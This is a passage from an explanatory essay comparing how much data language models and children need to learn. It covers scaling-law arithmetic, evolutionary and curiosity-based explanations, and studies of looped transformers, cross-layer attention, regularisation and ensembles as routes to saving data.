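Attempts to help small models by adding pictures have failed so far. The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* reports that no entry in the 2024 image track beat the organisers' own models, and neither did the only entry in 2025. The organisers suspect that their fixed image format limited the models, and captioned photographs are also a poor substitute for what a child experiences. A newer competition, EgoBabyVLM, uses about 1,000 hours of video from cameras on the heads of babies and small children. According to DonanımHaber's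 *En gelişmiş yapay zeka bile henüz bir bebek kadar zeki değil*, even the most advanced models performed below expectations on this untidy footage, which suggests that seeing what a child sees is not enough without a way to learn from it.

### Evolution and the size of the genome

A newborn brain is the product of hundreds of millions of years of evolution, while a language model starts from random parameters. Some psychologists think that infants have innate knowledge of objects, agents and events. Others think that evolution supplied only a brain structure that acquires such knowledge quickly. In either case, the few million words a child hears would build on what evolution had already supplied.

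Patel objects that the genome is too small to contain anything like a trained network. It has about 3 billion letters. Each is one of four and takes 2 bits to record, so the genome holds about 750 megabytes (Patel's figure of 3 gigabytes counts a full byte per letter). Patel says the leading models are terabytes in size. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, so the genome has less than a ten-thousandth of a bit for each.

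The genome therefore can't store what an adult knows, but it might still make the right things easy to learn. A transformer's design takes only a few hundred lines of code, and small changes to it can have large effects, as Dong and colleagues found when they held the attention weights fixed. Patel suggests that evolution found good settings for learning and good objectives to learn from, and that the equivalent of training a network's parameters still happens during a person's life. On this view, evolution helps explain the data gap because it produced a better learning method.

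He also argues that evolution can't explain why models need so much data for each additional skill. If the first trillions of tokens only gave a model what humans inherit from evolution, it should then learn a new programming language about as easily as an educated person does. Instead, developers pay hundreds of experts per skill to write examples and marking schemes. In reinforcement learning, a model may attempt one task hundreds or thousands of times, whereas a student might try a textbook problem once or twice.

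Models do better in this comparison when the new material is in the prompt. A current model can often use an unfamiliar programming tool after reading its documentation once. Lampinen and colleagues found a similar advantage for invented facts in the prompt. Models seem to lack an equally efficient way to turn what they read in a prompt into lasting knowledge. Prompts also have limits, as the word grids showed.

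### What people already know

Much of an adult's apparent speed comes from earlier learning. Dubey and colleagues demonstrated this in 2018 with a simple computer game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and monsters, and uses a key to open a door. People usually finished in less than two minutes. The researchers then removed familiar cues. In one version, plain coloured blocks replaced the recognisable objects. In others, textures hid which surfaces could support the player, objects with the same function looked different, or the whole game was turned on its side.

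Several of these changes slowed people down considerably. When the researchers hid all the main visual cues about objects at once, players took more than 20 minutes, moved almost at random and often resorted to memorising sequences of moves. Removing the meaning of the objects hardly affected a program that learned to play a smaller version of the game by trial and error, because it had never relied on knowing that ladders are for climbing. The program slowed down, however, when objects with the same function no longer looked alike.

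The experiment shows that comparing an adult with an untrained network mixes up the learning method with the knowledge already present. It doesn't show where people's knowledge comes from. If they acquired most of it in childhood, we still need to explain how children learn about gravity, doors and dangerous animals from a limited amount of experience. Even the hardest version left people some advantages, such as the expectation that objects persist and that actions have causes.

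### Curiosity and conversation

Children influence what they hear by pointing and asking questions, and the answers they get fit what they were just doing, often in simplified language. A language model has no such influence over the text it receives in its first phase of training. *Brains over Bots*, from the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, describes a framework that attributes the main difference to this way of learning from information rather than to how much information children receive.

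In principle, a learner that chooses its own data can need far less of it. Suppose a learner has to find a secret number between 1 and 1,024 by asking whether it is greater than other numbers. Ten questions are enough if each one halves the remaining range. If someone else picks the comparisons at random, the learner will usually need hundreds before only one number is left, because earlier answers already settle most of them.

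*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* accepts that this could explain the whole gap in theory, but doubts that children explore anywhere near that well. Their choices of what to look at and ask about are often unremarkable. The Transmitter adds that cultures differ greatly in how much adults speak directly to small children, yet the children learn to talk at about the same rate. If overheard speech works nearly as well as tailored conversation, then tailored conversation can't be essential.

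Rewarding curiosity has produced modest gains in experiments with machines. In simulations at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, virtual robots learned to follow commands such as "push left magenta dumbbell". Some received an extra reward whenever something challenged their picture of the world. Digital Trends' *Scientists made robots curious like toddlers, and it helped them learn language* reports that these robots learned in about half the time and began to play with objects without instructions. However, their simulated world was tiny, and a twofold improvement is small compared with a data gap of thousands of times.

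The 2025 BabyLM competition tested social learning in a track where a larger model taught a smaller one. In the winning entry, the small model continued a story, and a Llama model graded the result for coherence, readability and creativity. The small model scored 54.4 on language tasks, compared with 54.1 for the organisers' own teacher-based model and 63.0 for the previous year's best text-only design, which had no teacher. Presenting easier text before harder text, another idea borrowed from childhood, is popular with entrants but rarely helps. Changes to the network or its training objective have helped more.

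### Practising in a learned model

People may also get more from each experience by imagining how it could have gone differently. Someone who has nearly slipped on a wet step can picture what would have happened if they had been walking faster, and slow down next time. Programs can do something similar by learning a world model of the kind used in reinforcement learning and practising inside it.

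EfficientZero V2, a 2024 program by Wang and colleagues, combines such a model with a search through possible moves. It learns 26 Atari video games from about two hours of play each. Its median score was 1.29 times that of human players, and it beat them in 15 of the games. It failed badly in some games, such as Private Eye, where the player has to explore for a long time between rewards. It scored about 100 points there, while people score around 70,000. Dreamer 4, a program from 2025, learned to obtain diamonds in Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recordings, without playing the game during training.

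Whether this counts as data efficiency depends on what one calls data. AlphaZero, a program that mastered board games, played some 40 million games against itself. Byrnes argues that this number would still matter even if AlphaZero had learned the rules from only 100 games and imagined the rest. He thinks people can't catch up by imagining millions of games, because they take in little of their surroundings while daydreaming, so imagined practice would replace real experience rather than add to it. Others suspect that people run such simulations unconsciously and far faster than real time, but Byrnes finds this implausible.

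To practice this way, a language model would need an internal model that stays accurate when it tries something new. Training doesn't guarantee that, since even the Manhattan model with an accurate map could lose track of its location on long detours. Such mistakes would carry over into anything the network learned from imagined routes.

### Brain size and the scaling law

Larger networks usually need less data to reach a given accuracy. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses counts as one parameter, the brain has about 20 times as many parameters as the leading models, which Patel estimates have roughly 5 trillion. He uses a well-known formula to argue that having that many more parameters can't close the data gap.

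Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the formula in 2022, in the paper that introduced a model called Chinchilla. They trained about 400 models of different sizes and fitted their prediction error L to the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the error that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited text. The term with N is the error from having too few parameters, and the term with D is the error from having too little data. The fitted exponents were α ≈ 0.34 and β ≈ 0.28.

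The cost of training is roughly proportional to N × D. A model is compute-optimal if no other split between parameters and data would give a lower error for the same cost. In that case, raising N by 1 percent and lowering D by 1 percent leaves the error unchanged, which means that

αA / N^α = βB / D^β

The parameter term is therefore β/α ≈ 0.82 times the data term. Now let the number of parameters grow without limit, so that the parameter term disappears. To keep the error the same, the data term can rise to the former sum of the two. If D′ is the smaller amount of data that this requires,

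B / D′^β = (1 + β/α) × B / D^β

D / D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β) ≈ 1.82^3.57 ≈ 8.5

Infinitely many parameters would thus reduce the data needed by a factor of 8.5. Besiroglu and colleagues corrected the fit in 2024, and their exponents give a factor of about 7. Patel rounds the result to 10. Nobody knows how many parameters a synapse is worth, but the limit doesn't depend on that number.

Patel's starting point favours his conclusion, however. Developers often train small models on far more text than the compute-optimal amount, because small models are cheaper to run. Llama 3 8B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, roughly 90 times the usual 20 tokens per parameter. In such a model, the shortage of parameters causes most of the avoidable error, so adding parameters saves more data. The table applies the original exponents to different starting points.

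| Training data at the start | Saving with 20 times the parameters | Saving with unlimited parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Compute-optimal | 4.5-fold | 8.5-fold |
| 10 times the optimal amount | 12-fold | 29-fold |
| 100 times the optimal amount | 45-fold | 140-fold |

Part of the larger saving comes only from removing the surplus of text. Even a 140-fold saving would reduce the ratio between Qwen 3 and a 12-year-old from 250,000 to about 1,800. By this formula, size explains a useful part of the gap but leaves most of it unexplained.

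The extrapolation is uncertain, though. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula to models with up to about 16 billion parameters, and nobody has trained a network of 100 trillion parameters on 100 million words. The formula treats the two sources of error as independent, an assumption that may fail when parameters vastly outnumber tokens. It also assumes that the model is trained on new text throughout, although repeating the same text up to about four times works almost as well as adding more.

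The result is also sensitive to β. If the two exponents were equal, the saving would be 2^(1/β), which is 12 for β = 0.28 but about 1,000 for β = 0.1. The exponents describe one kind of network with one training method, so a different method could follow a different curve. Patel likewise concludes that people are on a different scaling curve.

The formula also measures error in predicting the next token, which people are not especially good at. Language models have been better at it than people since at least 2022. Even if we know how much data a larger network needs to reach the same error, we don't know how much it would need to learn a board game from an explanation or to keep track of seven boxes.

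### Missing pieces or a missing method

Learning to drive has become the standard example in this dispute. Patel says a teenager needs about 20 hours of practice. He estimates that even if the teenager's 16 years of earlier experience are counted, the total is three to four orders of magnitude less than what Tesla and Waymo have used. Sixteen years contain about 90,000 waking hours. Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles with its software in control. At 30 miles an hour, that is about 330 million hours, or nearly 4,000 times the teenager's waking hours. Waymo's 200 million miles without a driver are only about 70 times the teenager's total at the same speed, although the company also trains on billions of simulated miles.

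In a 2026 essay, Samuel Knoche argues that such comparisons are misleading. The 30 hours people spend learning to drive, he says, only adapt a brain that has already trained for almost two decades. He attributes most of the gap to differences in prior training, brain size, and the models' lack of practice in a learned world model. He expects the missing ingredients to resemble existing methods and to save data mainly by using more computation.

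Byrnes accepted that the teenager's earlier life has to count, but replied that the problem remains. Engineers could, in principle, let a general learning program spend the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then give it 30 hours of driving lessons. No existing program would then drive competently. If one could, he argued, somebody would already have used it, since that would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done. He therefore believes that the brain learns by a method nobody has discovered yet and that this method could save both data and computation.

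Knoche conceded that some ideas are still missing, especially for training a world model that carries over to new situations and supports learning on the job. But he disputed that the experiment would be easy, partly because the resulting network would be too large for a car's computer. He gave a 60 percent chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, with modest additions and about two years of varied driving experience, could learn to drive as well as a person. That version would need more than 1,000 times the memory of Tesla's current hardware.

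## Whether closer links between layers reduce the data needed

Poor integration between layers could waste training text. If a model needs one copy of a fact in its lower layers and another in its upper layers, it has to learn that fact twice. If such waste explains much of why models need more text than people do, a network whose layers share parameters, or have more access to each other's results, should learn as much as an ordinary network from fewer tokens.

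The hypothesis fails if networks with closer links between layers need as much text as before. It also loses support if they need less text, but extra computation or better training reduces the text needed by just as much in networks without closer links.

Researchers have built many networks with closer links between layers, but they usually report savings in compute, the amount of calculation that training takes, rather than data. Compute is roughly the calculation needed per token multiplied by the number of tokens, so a network can save data without saving compute. For example, a network that runs every layer twice but needs half as much text takes about the same compute to train.

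### Running the same layers again

A looped transformer sends its vectors through the same layers several times before it predicts a token. If F stands for the stack of layers and h⁽⁰⁾ for the vectors that enter it, each pass computes

h⁽ᵏ⁾ = F(h⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾)

Running 16 stored layers twice gives a model an effective depth of 32 layers. On the second pass, the bottom layers can use the top layers' output from the first, which is impossible in an ordinary forward pass. The model could then use a single store of facts for both steps of a two-hop question.

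In *How to Loop Your Transformer*, Ekbote, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026) trained looped and ordinary transformers from scratch. The models had 70 million to 1 billion parameters, were trained on 10 to 160 tokens per parameter, and ran for up to 32 passes. To measure the data saved, they trained ordinary models with a billion parameters on different amounts of text, fitted a curve to the prediction errors, and used it to estimate how much text an ordinary model would need to match a looped one. All the looped designs in this comparison needed less text than the ordinary model.

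Their results on compute give an idea of how much less data is needed. Models that made two passes and trained on 80 tokens per parameter reached a given error with less compute than ordinary models trained on 160. A second pass nearly doubles the compute needed per token, so these looped models must have learned about as much from their text as ordinary models learn from twice as much.

The data saving is real, but closer links between layers may not be the cause. At 160 tokens per parameter, a model is trained on eight times the compute-optimal amount of text, so any increase in capacity saves a lot of data. By the scaling formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, an ordinary model with twice as many parameters would need about 2.6 times less text to reach the same error, which is at least as large as the looped models' saving.

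Ekbote and colleagues also compared looped models of 300 million parameters with a model that had twice as many layers, each with its own parameters. The deeper model had a lower error at a similar training cost. However, the comparison doesn't isolate data efficiency, because the deeper model had about 50% more parameters and was trained on proportionally more text. The result gives no evidence that sharing parameters is better than having more of them.

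The researchers also loosened the sharing by giving each pass its own small correction to the shared parameters, which made the models 1.1 to 4.3 percent larger. This helped marginally with two passes and clearly with four or eight. The gains from adding passes shrank as the number of passes grew, and the smallest models eventually got worse, most clearly at 32 passes.

One of the designs also provides a route that standard transformers lack, from the top layer at one word to the bottom layer at the next. In a parallel loop transformer, each pass after the first receives the current token's starting vector e and the previous pass's output h from the preceding token. The original version, which simply added the two, did little better than an ordinary model. Ekbote and colleagues rescaled both vectors to a standard length and took a weighted average:

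input = g × ê + (1 − g) × ĥ

The hats mark the rescaled vectors, and g can be fixed at one half or learned. At a billion parameters, models with this change saved the most tokens of all the designs. But the extra route doesn't explain the saving, because a control that took h from the same token did about as well with two passes and better with four. The route's advantage is faster text generation. The model can run all the passes for a token at once because the outputs they need from the preceding token are already available.

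### What looping does not save

Looping adds computation but not storage capacity. Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison by Saunshi and colleagues, in which looped models matched ordinary models of the same total depth on reasoning tasks but did much worse on memorisation. We would expect this if the number of parameters limits how much a network can store. Reusing the same parameters could still avoid duplicate copies of facts within that limit.

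The usual comparison also favours looping because it fixes the number of parameters, whereas a developer can choose a larger model and less text, or a smaller model and more text. Chen and colleagues cite Schwethelm and colleagues (2026), who tuned model size and data together, compared models of equal depth, and found that models did worse the more they relied on repeated layers.

Chen and colleagues reached a milder conclusion with their design, which repeats only a middle group of layers. On text the model saw only once, the best number of passes through these layers was between one and two at every training budget. Giving the two passes separate parameters reduced the compute needed by a further 6 to 8 percent.

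The most striking claimed data saving is for HRM-Text, a related model with a billion parameters that trained on only 40 billion tokens. It competed with open models two to seven times its size on reasoning benchmarks. However, it trained on instructions paired with responses rather than ordinary text, so Chen and colleagues think it is hard to isolate how much looping contributed.

### Ten passes over the same text

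Looping might matter more when text is scarce. Chen and colleagues trained models on the same 100 million tokens, repeated ten times, which is close to the BabyLM limit. The models had between 120 million and 1.4 billion parameters and made between 1 and 12 passes through their middle layers. Under these conditions, networks overfit, memorising the training text and getting worse at predicting anything else.

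The best number of passes rose from about one at the smallest compute budget to about seven at the largest. A looped model matched the best error of the single-pass models with 2.2 times less compute, even though the researchers had carefully tuned the single-pass models against overfitting. Both kinds of model used the same 100 million tokens, so the looped model saved only compute. With equal compute at the largest budget, the looped model's error was 0.11 nats lower. A single-pass model should need some extra text to match that, but the researchers did not measure how much.

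The study's control experiment suggests why looping helped. When each pass had its own parameters, the network was just as deep and its layers were connected in the same way, but the advantage over the single-pass models disappeared. The benefit therefore came from having fewer parameters with which to memorise the text, which makes looping a form of regularisation (a way to limit overfitting). The result isn't evidence that the layers shared their knowledge better.

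Another experiment in the same paper shows how far a compute saving can be from a data saving. Chen and colleagues took an ordinary transformer and added a link that carries an early result e directly to later layers. It replaces the residual stream h with

Norm(h) + αe

where Norm rescales h to a standard length and α sets the strength of the link. At the largest budget in this series, the ordinary transformer needed 1.25 times as much compute to reach the same error.

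The linked model also did best with slightly more text for its size, at 6 tokens per parameter instead of 5. Training compute C is about 6NT for N parameters and T tokens. With r tokens per parameter, N is T/r, so

T = √(rC / 6)

Raising r from 5 to 6 and dividing C by 1.25 therefore multiplies T by √(1.2 / 1.25) ≈ 0.98. The model needed 20 percent less compute but only about 2 percent less text.

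In the paper's largest reported saving, a 7.4-billion-parameter model that gained extra layers partway through training matched a 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 model with roughly 20 times less compute. An ordinary transformer trained on the same text as the 7.4-billion-parameter model would have needed only about 1.8 times as much compute to reach the same prediction error, so most of the saving must come from other changes since 2020, including better training text.

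### Letting each layer choose among earlier results

In an ordinary transformer, every step reads the plain sum of everything written before it. Attention Residuals, which the team behind the Kimi models proposed in March 2026, replace this sum with a weighted average. González-Martínez, Nazari and colleagues (2026), in *Depth Memory*, write it as follows. Let v₀ be a token's starting vector and vᵢ the output of step i, where each attention or feed-forward step counts separately. The input to step l is then

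aₗ = Σᵢ αₗᵢ vᵢ

αₗᵢ = exp(qₗ · v̂ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(qₗ · v̂ⱼ)

Both sums run over all earlier steps, and v̂ᵢ is vᵢ rescaled to a standard length. Each step has its own learned query vector qₗ, which is the same for every token. The weights still differ between tokens because the outputs compared with the query differ.

This is self-attention applied across the layers at one word instead of across the words at one layer. Suppose three earlier outputs score 2, 0 and 0. Their weights are then about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, so the next step's input comes mostly from the first output. An ordinary transformer would weight all three equally. Because the weights sum to one, the input also avoids the steady growth with depth that causes the curse of depth.

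The Kimi team reported gains in a large mixture-of-experts model, a design that uses only some of its feed-forward parameters for each token. Yandex then adopted the method for an 80-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), its technical report, says the method reduced prediction error by about 0.017 in tests on models with 5 to 15 billion parameters. Scores rose by about 3 points on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, and by 4.9 points on school maths problems. Yandex used a version that needs fewer computing resources because it groups several steps together and attends to each group's total.

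Reducing error by 0.017 saves little training text. By the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, a model trained on 300 billion tokens would need about 1.3 times as many to improve by that amount. Adopting Attention Residuals did not lead Yandex to use less data, either. The final model's general training alone used 17.5 trillion tokens, about 120,000 times the number of words a 12-year-old in a talkative home has heard.

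In an independent test at Tencent, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained 20 transformer designs with the same text, settings and number of steps (*Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*). Attention Residuals lowered the average score on 12 benchmarks from 48.3 to 42.2 percent at 1.2 billion parameters and from 49.9 to 43.2 percent at 3 billion. Chance can't explain these drops, because repeated runs of the ordinary model differed by only a few tenths of a point. Replacing the residual stream with a fixed learned average of all earlier outputs made no clear difference.

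The test may not have been fair, because Zhao and colleagues wrote their own version of the method and did not tune the settings for each design. Chen and colleagues found that reusing an ordinary transformer's settings can hide a real improvement. But the wrong settings raised their error by only 0.008, whereas Attention Residuals raised the error by 13 percent in the Tencent test. A difference in implementation therefore seems a more likely explanation for the Tencent result than poor tuning.

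*Delta Attention Residuals* (Luo, Cai and Hu, 2026) shows how much such details matter by comparing two versions of the method. In one, a step attends to the running totals left by earlier layers, and the weighted average of those totals replaces the residual stream. In the other, a step attends to the separate changes that layers or groups of layers made, and adds the result to the stream. The table gives perplexity, which is the exponential of the prediction error, so lower is better.

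| Parameters | Ordinary | Running totals, replacing the stream | Separate changes, added to the stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 38.71 | 37.39 | 37.08 |
| 533 million | 32.00 | 31.75 | 31.16 |
| 1.0 billion | 29.70 | 31.76 | 29.19 |
| 7.6 billion | 17.43 | 18.58 | 16.00 |

Running totals at neighbouring layers are nearly the same, so the attention step weights them almost equally and can no longer pick out a useful result. Luo and colleagues present the version with running totals as the original method, but the formula above uses separate outputs. That version's failures in the larger models may therefore be weak evidence about what the Kimi team built.

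These runs were also very short. The largest model trained on about 1.3 billion tokens, less than 0.2 tokens per parameter, so the results mainly show which version learns faster at the start. The Tencent models trained for much longer, on about 19 tokens per parameter at the smaller size.

González-Martínez and colleagues also improved results by adding to the ordinary stream instead of replacing it. Their design gives each token a fixed-size memory of earlier outputs, which every step can query. At 400 million and 1.5 billion parameters, it had lower perplexity than both an ordinary transformer and Attention Residuals. Better access to earlier outputs thus appears to help somewhat when the ordinary stream stays intact.

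However, all these links run upwards, so a lower layer still can't use a higher layer's output in the same pass. Even if the method works as well as its supporters report, the model still needs duplicate copies.

### Predicting the next internal vector

A network can also become better integrated without any new connections. Teoh and colleagues, whose Manhattan models came up in connection with the taxi routes, changed only the training objective. Alongside the transformer, they trained a small helper network g to predict the transformer's next internal vector from the current one and the token that comes next:

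ĥₜ₊₁ = g(hₜ, xₜ₊₁)

Here hₜ is the top layer's vector at position t and xₜ₊₁ is the actual next token. In outline, training then reduces

token error + λ × distance between ĥₜ₊₁ and hₜ₊₁

where λ sets how much the added objective counts. The transformer does not need the helper to generate text.

An ordinary transformer has little need to gather its record of a situation in one vector, because attention can always retrieve information from earlier positions. The added objective rewards doing so. The helper receives only one vector and one token, so it can predict the next vector only if the current one already contains whatever else the next one depends on. In the taxi example, the vector at one corner and the move "N" must together determine the vector at the next corner. This has the same form as the rule for state tracking. A network could make the helper's prediction easy by giving every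 position the same vector, but then it could not predict the tokens.

Researchers could recover 94.8 percent of Manhattan's streets from the model trained with the added objective, compared with 81.9 percent from a similar model trained without it. This is the clearest case so far in which a change aimed at a network's internal record produced a better world model.

This result doesn't show how much the change reduces the data needed. The ordinary model might also have reached 94.8 percent after training on more routes, but a comparison at a single amount of training can't show how many more it would need, or whether it would get there at all. Taxi routes are also an easy case for this objective, because the moves completely determine the position. In a story, the next word often adds information that can't be worked out from the earlier words.

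### A larger saving without closer links

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) measured data savings directly, without changing the connections between layers. They asked how much a model can learn from 200 million tokens of web text with unlimited compute. Under the usual training recipe, repeating the data more or adding parameters eventually made the models overfit and perform worse.

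The first remedy was stronger weight decay, a common form of regularisation that shrinks all parameters slightly at each training step. The best setting for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one. With this stronger decay, prediction error kept falling as the models grew. The researchers then built an ensemble by training several models separately on the same text, each with a different random start and order of examples, and averaging their predictions.

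To express these gains as data savings, they trained models with the usual recipe on 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens and fitted a curve to the lowest errors. If a new recipe reaches some error with D tokens and the usual recipe would need D′ tokens by the curve, the saving is D′/D.

| Recipe, with 200 million tokens | Data saving |
|---|---|
| Strong weight decay, one model of 1.4 billion parameters | 2.09-fold |
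| Strong weight decay, unlimited parameters (extrapolated) | 2.29-fold |
| Weight decay and an ensemble of five such models | 3.75-fold |
| Weight decay, unlimited models of unlimited size (extrapolated) | 5.17-fold |

The figure of 5.17 is thus an estimate of a limit that no real model can reach. It depends on several successive curve fits, each based on a handful of points. The 3.75-fold saving comes from an ensemble that the researchers actually trained.

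A single small model can also keep most of the saving. Kim and colleagues generated text with an ensemble of eight models of 300 million parameters each, then trained one new model of that size on a mixture of this text and the original. The new model kept 83 percent of the ensemble's advantage over a single well-regularised model.

In a test of further training on mathematics, the data saving was larger still, at about 17.5 times. An ensemble of eight models, each starting from the same pretrained Llama model and trained on 4 billion tokens, averaged 40.6 percent on three maths benchmarks. A single model trained on 73 billion tokens with the standard settings averaged 39.2 percent. But some of the saving came from better settings for the individual models, and the pretrained model had already learned from a vast amount of text.

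These results are some evidence against the hypothesis. The members of an ensemble share no parameters, and no layer in one takes input from a layer in another. The ensemble combines only their final predictions, yet it saves more data than looping appears to.

Kim and colleagues point to an explanation that doesn't involve integration. Training text often contains several clues to the same answer, and a single network tends to learn only one of them. Networks with different random starts learn different clues, so a group of them uses more of the evidence. If this is right, ordinary training wastes data because each network stops learning new clues once it has one that works.

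Their curves also allow a rough comparison with looping on repeated text. If the curves held for the models that Chen and colleagues trained, the error reduction of 0.11 from looping would match the effect of training on about 1.4 times as much text. That is less than strong weight decay achieves on its own. The gains from looping and weight decay probably overlap, since both methods limit overfitting.

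### The size of the savings and the missing experiment

All of these savings are small compared with the data gap between language models and people. A 5.17-fold saving would reduce the ratio of Qwen 3's training data to the language data of a 12-year-old in a talkative home from 250,000 to about 48,000. If looping saved another factor of two and the savings multiplied, the ratio would fall to about 24,000.

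The experiment by Kim and colleagues also shows this. They trained models on 200 million tokens, roughly what Patel estimates a person takes in by adulthood. With all the improvements combined, the models learned as much as they would have from about a billion tokens with the usual training recipe. That is still far less than the roughly 36 trillion tokens used to train Qwen 3.

Integration may still be important, because closer links between layers don't necessarily make a network better integrated. Zhang and Chen trained plain looped networks whose layers could have reused a single store of facts, but the networks failed almost completely at two-hop questions about entities that had never been the intermediate step. If looping often leaves knowledge this fragmented, its modest data saving is weak evidence of how much data integration would save.

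None of these studies varied how well a network's knowledge is integrated and then measured how much text it needed. Ekbote and colleagues measured how much text their looped models needed, but did not test whether the models could use a fact in more places. Teoh and colleagues improved their model's internal map, but the comparison of streets doesn't measure how many fewer routes the model needed in training.

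The two-hop experiment by Zhang, Wang and colleagues comes closest to testing this. When the two halves of their network shared parameters, it could often use a fact as the second step of a question even if no practice question had used that fact that way. Facts that did appear in practice questions were each the second step in about seven of them. Sharing could make many such questions unnecessary, but the researchers did not vary their number, so the size of the saving is unknown. The facts were also invented and written in a fixed format, and two-hop questions are only a small part of what a language model learns from ordinary text.

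A direct test would compare networks with and without closer links between layers, keeping parameter count, compute and the quality of regularisation tuning equal. Researchers would train each kind on several amounts of text and measure integration separately, for example by testing whether the networks can combine facts they have only seen apart, or whether different routes to the same place lead to the same predictions. They would then teach each network a new task and count the examples it needed. The results would support the hypothesis if the better-integrated networks needed far fewer examples and the advantage grew with measured integration.
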